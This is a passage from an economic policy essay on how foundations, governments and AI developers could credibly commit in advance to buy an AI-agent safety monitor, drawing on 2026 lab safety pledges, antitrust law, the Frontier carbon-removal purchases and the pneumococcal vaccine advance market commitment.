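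Kaplan may be right about that, since a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to a careless one. But under both new policies, a developer's actions depend on those of its rivals, and the tool maker can't build a business on such a promise. Its contract should require each developer to pay even if a competitor releases an unmonitored agent the week before payment is due.

Developers have kept some promises to pay for outside safety work, such as OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. But the sums were small, and there was no four-year wait before payment in which the companies could change their minds.

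### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

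Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the government announced no way to enforce it. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and has no end date, so it doesn't commit companies for a fixed period. Any signatory could apparently withdraw without owing damages, though it would have to explain itself to a president who can make trouble for it in other ways.

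The companies have since accepted some dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

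A company will have an ordinary contract with its auditor, which could last for years or cover a single report. Auditors may create some demand for monitors, because they will need ways to check whether a company's controls work. As with an insurer's requirement, this could help the tool maker sell a finished product, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy a monitor in 2030.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six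 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic therefore began to keep this promise within about a month. But "ongoing" doesn't specify how many years the commitment will last. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. A contract with a fixed term and a notice period would answer much of that objection.

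Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, promising outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months with limited access.

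*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes a pilot that lasts only six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access they request, and it can request redactions before publication. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't list a right for either side to leave early, but a supplier would worry more about what happens after the six weeks. The two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

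Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot as a useful, voluntary step with credible partners, but thought OpenAI was retreating from the stronger pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as a first phase and says it meets the commitments in the White House accord. That could be true, because the accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but not for employee-level access.

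Transluce also makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do, and the agreement lets it use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. This shows that a frontier developer will allow outside safety tools to be used on its models under controlled conditions, but not whether OpenAI would pay for them, because Transluce is accepting no payment for the pilot beyond its computing costs.

### Who would sign for the group?

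The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious organiser. Its four founders announced it soon after making their 2023 commitments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, and Amazon and Meta joined later. But only four of those six companies signed the 2026 accord, alongside Nvidia and SpaceX. Any purchasing group would have to choose whether to start with the forum's members, the accord's signatories or any company willing to pay.

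The forum's research fund, the AI Safety Fund, could pay for only about a twelfth of the monitor. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press calls for a larger fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the people who assess each company's models.

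That proposal is for hiring assessors rather than buying tools, and no company has publicly agreed to the levy. But the same arrangement could pay for the monitor. If five companies contributed an average of $30 million, the fund would receive $150 million in a year, more than the monitor's full price. The fund's income would depend on how much the industry was building, so it would need to save in good years to meet a commitment that came due after a crash.

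The consortium's legal form matters more to the tool maker than its name. If the consortium signed through a body with no assets, the tool maker would need either a right to claim against the members or cash from them that they couldn't take back.

### Can competitors buy together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors, whether buyers or sellers, to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court let a beet grower sue California sugar refiners that had allegedly agreed on the price they would pay for beets. The growers had few other customers, and the monitor's maker would also have few. If the leading developers agreed to pay no more than $5 million for any monitor, they would be organising the hold-up that the maker fears.

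Courts treat other kinds of joint buying more leniently. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that buying cooperatives can reduce their members' costs and that courts should usually weigh the benefits against the harms. An advance purchase commitment should be among the easier arrangements to defend, because it offers a supplier more than the market would and may lead to a new product.

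The details of the agreement could still create antitrust problems for the developers. A promise to buy no other monitor might shut out a better one. An agreement not to release any agent that failed the test might be good for the public, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back products. Meetings about the monitor could let them exchange release dates or prices. An independent body that ran the purchase and kept each company's information separate would reduce these risks, as Tech Policy Press suggests for its assessment fund.

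A developer that regretted the deal in 2030 might also claim that the contract was illegal, so it didn't have to pay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959). An onion buyer had refused to complete a purchase on the ground that it was part of an illegal plan to keep onion prices up, and the court made him pay. That precedent helps the tool maker, but a lawsuit could still take years, so the tool maker should ask the group to get legal advice, and if possible the government's view, before research begins.

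### How a group of companies buys carbon removal

The best precedent for companies buying ahead is the carbon-removal group Frontier, whose name has nothing to do with frontier AI. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey launched it in April 2022 with $925 million to spend on carbon removal by 2030. Two of the five founders, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, have frontier AI laboratories.

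Each member decides how much to spend each year. Frontier, which Stripe owns, adds up the money, assesses suppliers and arranges contracts on the members' behalf. It buys in two main ways. Early-stage suppliers can get a prepurchase, usually about $500,000 paid in advance, and Frontier's members accept that they may never receive the carbon removal. Suppliers ready to build at a larger scale can get an offtake agreement, a binding contract to buy a certain number of tons at an agreed price if the supplier delivers them and can prove it.

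In Frontier's first offtake agreement, in May 2023, buyers promised Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2030, or about $470 a ton. Charm turns plant waste into an oil and pumps it underground. By late 2025, Frontier had offtake agreements worth over $600 million with more than a dozen suppliers. The suppliers had delivered only a small part of the tons they had sold, so the buyers had yet to pay most of the money.

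In 2026 Frontier is in the fifth of its nine years. Large companies have signed binding orders through it for products that barely exist, but many of the deliveries aren't due until nearer 2030, so it's too early to know whether the companies will pay for everything they ordered.

Carbon removal is also easier for these companies to buy together than AI safety tools. Meta and Alphabet don't compete on carbon removal, and a ton removed by one supplier does as much good as a ton removed by another. Neither company could use coding agents to copy Charm's work for $1 million, and a delivery from Charm won't reveal that Google's products are worse than Meta's.

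AI developers could still copy the two kinds of contract. Five of them could prepurchase prototype monitors from several rival firms for $500,000 each, with each developer contributing $100,000 per prototype. They could then offer a $120 million offtake agreement to a firm whose prototype worked. If a working prototype raised the full monitor's chance of success from 40% to 70%, and the remaining cost and wait were unchanged, the firm would break even with about a 42% chance that the developers would honour the agreement, down from 73%.

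### Would the monitor's maker take their order?

Developers have the legal power to promise far enough ahead, and Meta and Alphabet already do so for carbon removal. Their AI safety commitments tend to be much shorter. The OpenAI pilots last for weeks or months, and the last of the accord's current deadlines is in January 2027. The consortium would need to reserve money now for a purchase that might fall well outside its members' research plans.

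A court could make a developer pay the full price, as it could an insurer. The protection this gives the tool maker depends on how the five members divide the debt. Suppose the adjudicator has a 10% chance of being unfair, and each member independently has a 10% chance of avoiding payment. The table shows three ways to write the contract.

| What the contract provides | What the tool maker can expect |
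|---|---|
| The whole order lapses if any member fails to pay | About a 53% chance of $120 million, otherwise nothing |
| Each member owes only its own $24 million | 81% of the price on average |
| The tool maker can claim the whole price from any member | About a 90% chance of $120 million |

The first contract falls well short of the monitor's break-even figure of 0.73, even though each member is quite reliable. The other two contracts pass. These figures assume that the members decide separately, but one company's refusal could easily encourage the rest to refuse too. Under the third contract, the others would have good reason to stop a company from refusing, because they would have to cover its share.

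Each member would be strongly tempted to refuse to pay. If it could copy the monitor for $1 million, it would save $23 million of its $24 million share. It might worry about damages and bad publicity, but it would have little fear of losing future suppliers if it expected AI to write most of its safety tools by then. The best protection is for the developers to start using early versions of the monitor in 2028, so that by 2030 their engineers depend on it and want their companies to pay.

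A developer can also avoid paying without openly breaking the contract, by being slow to supply its agents for the monitor's test. The tool maker should ask for a clause that treats the monitor as having passed for any developer that doesn't supply its agents within, say, 60 days. If a developer objected to that clause in 2026, that would be evidence that it might stall in 2030.

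## Can several institutions together make a more credible buyer?

A foundation could afford the monitor but would never use it. Developers would use it but could copy it, and a safety institute could test it but couldn't pay for it. They might do better by dividing the work, as governments, charities and international agencies did when they promised to buy pneumococcal vaccines. The governments that supplied most of the money owed it to the World Bank rather than to the manufacturers, who had more reason to trust the Bank.

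### How the vaccine commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment (AMC) for vaccines against it. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, lists what each promised:

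| Donor | Commitment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | $635 million | 42% |
| United Kingdom | $485 million | 32% |
| Canada | $200 million | 13% |
| Russia | $80 million | 5% |
| Norway | $50 million | 3% |
| Gates Foundation | $50 million | 3% |

The donors signed binding grant agreements with the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm. Some paid on a fixed schedule and others when the IBRD asked. The IBRD held their payments on its balance sheet, and in June 2009 it signed an Offer Agreement with Gavi. The version of that agreement in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) required the IBRD to pay Gavi up to $1.5 billion as vaccine bills came in. Gavi added its part of the price, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, ran the tenders and bought the vaccine.

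If a donor failed to pay on time, the IBRD had to cover the shortfall from its own funds. It charged 0.30% a year for this on whatever the donors hadn't yet paid, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Financial Statements June 2021* (2021). By June 2021 no donor owed anything, and the guarantee had ended.

The guarantee removed one of the manufacturers' main worries. A firm deciding in 2010 whether to expand its factory could rely on the IBRD's triple-A credit rating instead of having to guess what state Italy's finances would be in years later. A minister who wanted the money back would also have had to break an agreement with a bank that other governments own.

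Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts. Each promised to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year and received the same share of the $1.5 billion. UNICEF at first paid $7 a dose, which combined the vaccine's long-term price, initially no more than $3.50, with a top-up from the AMC. Gavi explains that each firm's top-up ran out after about a fifth of its doses, and the firm then had to keep supplying the vaccine at the long-term price.

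The guarantee covered the donors' money but not the orders. UNICEF's model contract required minimum orders only in the first three years, set at 20%, 15% and 10% of the firm's promised annual supply. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years could count on orders for 13.5 million of its 300 million doses. Those orders would earn it about $47 million of its $225 million top-up, and the rest depended on poor countries wanting the vaccine.

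UNICEF could also leave on 90 days' notice, without penalty, if its governing body decided that taking part was no longer appropriate. Gavi and the IBRD could cancel payments if, for example, a vaccine lost its licence or they found an "irremediable dilution" in how far the AMC was meeting its objectives. That phrase is vague enough to worry a supplier. But both institutions had to agree to cancel, so political pressure on Gavi alone wouldn't have been enough.

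Manufacturers signed a registration agreement with Gavi and the IBRD. Gavi's *Master Definitions Schedule* (2009) generally barred anyone who hadn't signed an AMC document from enforcing it. Gavi, the IBRD and UNICEF also kept their legal immunities, whereas the Center for Global Development's working group had wanted government sponsors to waive theirs. Manufacturers therefore relied less on the courts than the group had intended, and more on the World Bank's reputation for paying what it owed.

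An independent assessment committee decided which vaccines qualified, and its decisions were final. Its nine to eleven members served for up to six years and could serve a second term. The panel that chose them included two manufacturers' associations, Gavi, the IBRD and the WHO. Among other requirements, a vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains found in serious cases in the target region. The committee could relax the requirements if no firm could meet them in time, but not tighten them.

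### What the commitment achieved

In March 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million vaccine doses a year, and they later signed contracts for more. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines by 2016. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

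That estimate measures the benefit of the vaccines, and many of those children might have received them without an AMC. To judge what the AMC added, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a severe form of diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period but had no AMC for rotavirus. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer babies would have received pneumococcal vaccine.

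One comparison between two vaccines is weak evidence, because the vaccines differed in other ways too. All three economists also helped design the AMC. They acknowledge that they can't know when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. They argue that the vaccines did so much good for their price that even a small chance of speeding up their use would make the AMC worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of the spending, but a tool maker can't learn from it how strongly firms respond to such a promise.

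The larger difficulty in applying this example to AI safety tools is that these vaccines already existed or were in late clinical trials. The AMC mainly had to persuade companies to build enough capacity for poor countries. It is therefore better evidence that a group of buyers can get suppliers to expand production than that a group can get them to start four years of research. Kremer and colleagues think politics favours products that are nearly ready, because their makers have more reason to lobby and politicians want results while they are still in office.

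The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a price of $5 per child, less than half the original long-term price of $10.50 for three doses. It argued that the AMC was subsidising two rich companies and doing too little to bring in competitors.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with what it takes to persuade a firm to take part, not with the cost of making a dose. That amount may also have to cover new factories and the risk that richer countries will demand the same discount. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 does more good than offering $2 even if there is only a 4% risk that the firms would refuse $2, though the result depends on how the sponsor would have used the savings. They concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

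On competition, they reply that UNICEF held back part of the money for later suppliers. This may have encouraged the Serum Institute of India, which signed a contract in June 2020 at $2 a dose, although its vaccine had also received a lot of push funding. The same approach could prevent the monitor from being developed. If the sponsors kept back half of the $120 million for a second firm, the first couldn't expect to recover its research costs, even if it fully trusted the promise.

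The AMC's offer was due to stay open until the end of 2020. But two days after the Serum Institute signed, the donors moved all the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). Gavi's figures imply that about $187 million was still unallocated. Moving the money may have been sensible in a pandemic, but a fourth manufacturer hoping to join had no protection without a signed supply contract, even though the World Bank backed the fund. Project BioShield had also left companies without contracts unprotected.

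### Devices that make a promise harder to break

The AMC's sponsors used several methods that buyers of AI safety tools could copy. Each method guards against a particular way a buyer could break its promise, so a tool maker needs to know which of these it fears most.

Escrow guards against the buyer running out of money or wanting to spend it on something else. Whoever holds the money should have to pay the tool maker as soon as the adjudicator approves the tool. If the buyer's consent were also required, the buyer could withhold it until the tool maker accepted a lower price. If no tool qualifies by the deadline, the money should go to another safety project, so that the buyer can't get it back by making the test impossible. Escrow makes the buyer more credible, but the buyer can't use the money in an emergency and gives up any extra return from riskier investments.

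A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. For the monitor, the document could be the adjudicator's certificate. The bank would normally have to pay even if the buyer was disputing the contract, so a small firm wouldn't need to survive a two-year lawsuit before being paid. The buyer can keep its cash invested in the meantime, but the bank will charge a fee and may demand collateral. The buyer also has to pay before any dispute is resolved. Banks often issue these letters for a year at a time, so the tool maker should have the right to collect the money, and place it in escrow, if the bank refuses to renew.

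A guarantor promises to pay if the buyer doesn't. When Gavi bought COVID-19 vaccines on behalf of many countries, its *COVAX Committed Purchase Arrangement* provided for a down payment from each country and set a 21-day deadline for a financial guarantee. At the World Bank's rate of 0.30%, guaranteeing the whole price of the monitor would cost $360,000 a year. A private guarantor would probably charge a new AI consortium much more than the World Bank charged established governments. The guarantor would also want a say over changes to the contract, since a looser test could cost it money.

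A guarantee covers only what the buyer owes. If an American agency cancelled the monitor under its usual rules, it might owe $22 million, and the guarantor would owe no more than that. The contract can address this by setting a minimum cancellation payment, which the buyer must make even if it no longer wants the tool. The drawback is that this makes it expensive for the buyer to switch if it finds something better.

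Firm orders serve a similar purpose, and at least one supplier has cut its price to get them. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to lower the long-term price of its vaccine from $3.50 to $3.40, and then to $3.30 from 2014. In return, Gavi guaranteed that price on 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015, far more than the standard minimum. Gavi therefore got a discount of about 6% by making three years of orders more certain. The discount also applied to all the remaining doses in Pfizer's first two contracts.

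Governments also often can't set money aside for a distant year. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), created in 2006, avoids this problem by selling bonds to investors and passing the proceeds to Gavi. Governments that have made long-term pledges then fund the repayments. IFFIm (2026) says it has raised more than $10 billion this way.

Suppose a government pledged $10 million a year for 15 years towards AI safety tools. At an interest rate of 4%, an organisation like IFFIm could raise up to about $111 million by selling bonds against the pledge, and put the money in escrow immediately. A later government that stopped paying would harm the bondholders, and probably its own reputation as a borrower, but the tool maker's money would be safe. The government would pay $150 million in total, and later governments would still be paying in 2041 for a monitor that people might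 have stopped using by 2033.

Early money can also help lower prices. In November 2025 Gavi and UNICEF announced a deal to cut the price of a malaria vaccine to $2.99 a dose. IFFIm provided money early so that Gavi could negotiate the deal, which IFFIm expects to save Gavi about $90 million by 2030. But bonds are a cumbersome way to buy one monitor. IFFIm has to maintain a high credit rating to borrow cheaply, and each donor has to fit its pledge into its own laws and budget. Brazil made a political commitment to IFFIm in 2006, but its pledge didn't take effect until 2018. Bonds would make more sense for a fund that planned to buy a series of tools.

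None of these devices helps if the adjudicator rejects a good monitor. The vaccine committee's members served the long terms Kremer recommended, suppliers helped choose them, and Gavi published their decisions. The rule against stricter requirements also protected companies that had already started work. Copying that rule exactly would be risky for AI, because a test written in 2026 might be far too easy for a 2030 monitor. A better rule would let the committee replace the recordings of AI agents each year, using a method both sides agreed on at the start, while the required detection rate stayed the same.

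### A combined promise to buy the monitor

Suppose a foundation, a government and a group of frontier developers divide the $120 million price. The foundation puts its $60 million in escrow. The government signs a contract for $40 million but keeps its right to cancel, and the developers sign contracts totalling $20 million. The table gives an assumed probability (h) that each will honour its commitment.

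| Source of the money | Amount | Assumed h | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, in escrow | $60 million | 0.95 | $57 million |
| Government contract | $40 million | 0.5 | $20 million |
| Developers' contracts | $20 million | 0.8 | $16 million |
| Total | $120 million | 0.78 | $93 million |

The weighted average is about 0.78, above the break-even figure of 0.73, so the firm should go ahead. A government that promised the whole $120 million with an h of 0.5 would fall well short of break-even. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a firm that estimated any of the three differently could reach a different answer.

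The government's $40 million pledge is useful even though the firm thinks the government may well cancel it. The firm needs about $87.5 million to justify its research, and the foundation and the developers would together pay only $73 million on average. The government's pledge closes that gap. If the government cancels, the firm can still collect $80 million from the others, whereas a firm that relied on the government alone might only recover its costs.

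Once the research starts, each party has to owe its share regardless of what the others do, as in a consortium of developers. If the three decided independently whether to pay, and the whole order lapsed when any one of them didn't, the firm would have only a 38% chance of getting its $120 million. The sponsors can still safely insist that everyone signs before the research starts.

The escrow figure of 0.95 assumes that the firm trusts the adjudicator almost completely, since little except an unfair decision could keep the firm from getting the money. With a 10% chance of an unfair decision, the escrow's h could be no higher than 0.9, and the average would fall to 0.75, which is still just enough. With a 25% chance, all three promises would be worth less, and the average would fall to about 0.63. Adding more sponsors doesn't spread this risk, because they all rely on the same decision.

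The foundation's share could be smaller than $60 million. If the developers still promised $20 million, the foundation could put in about $48 million and leave $52 million to the government, and the firm would just break even. So each dollar in escrow can make a somewhat larger government promise usable. A foundation might like that, since it would get a $120 million order for less than half the price. But the firm would have no margin for error, so it would be foolish to accept unless it was very sure of its estimates.

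The sponsors would also need someone to do the World Bank's job. An ordinary bank could hold the escrow, a safety institute could help run the test, and an independent panel could make the final decision. The firm could sign a separate contract with each sponsor or, more simply, one contract with a purchasing body that had enough assets of its own.

### Slow agreements and outdated tools

The pneumococcal donors pledged in 2007 and signed the legal agreements in 2009, and the first supply contracts followed in March 2010. If the monitor's sponsors also took three years to reach a supply contract, the firm would start in late 2029 and finish in late 2033. By then somebody else might have built the monitor, or AI agents might have changed so much that nobody wanted it.

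Changing the agreement could be slow too. Gavi and the IBRD had to consult the donors before altering the Offer Agreement, and needed all the donors' written consent to change the manufacturers' registration agreement. These requirements made the terms more stable for suppliers, but they would be awkward for an AI safety tool, whose sponsors might need to agree within weeks on how to test a new kind of agent.

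The sponsors would also have more to disagree about than vaccine donors did, including whether to publish each company's results and whether the monitor must run on secret systems. If they were still arguing after the firm started work, it could end up building three different monitors and being paid for only one. The sponsors should therefore settle these disagreements before signing and give one body the power to make routine decisions.

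The foundation could avoid some of the delay by signing first and putting its money in escrow, with terms that let other sponsors add theirs later. The firm shouldn't count on that extra money until the other sponsors have signed, however confident the foundation is that they will.

The other objection is that the sponsors could lock up $60 million for four years and then have to buy an outdated tool. This risk is serious because the same features that reassure the tool maker prevent the sponsors from changing their minds. The AMC's donors could move their unallocated money to COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 because no manufacturer had a contract for it. The sponsors couldn't spend money already promised to the monitor's maker on a better idea.

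An exit clause would give the sponsors some flexibility back, but the firm could accept only a small chance that they would use it. Under the combined promise, the firm expects to receive $93 million for a qualifying monitor and needs about $87.5 million. If the sponsors could leave without paying, the firm could tolerate only about a 6% chance that they would. If they had to pay the firm $60 million to leave, it could tolerate about 17%. The sponsors could then abandon an outdated monitor for half the price, and the firm would still recover three times what it had spent on research.
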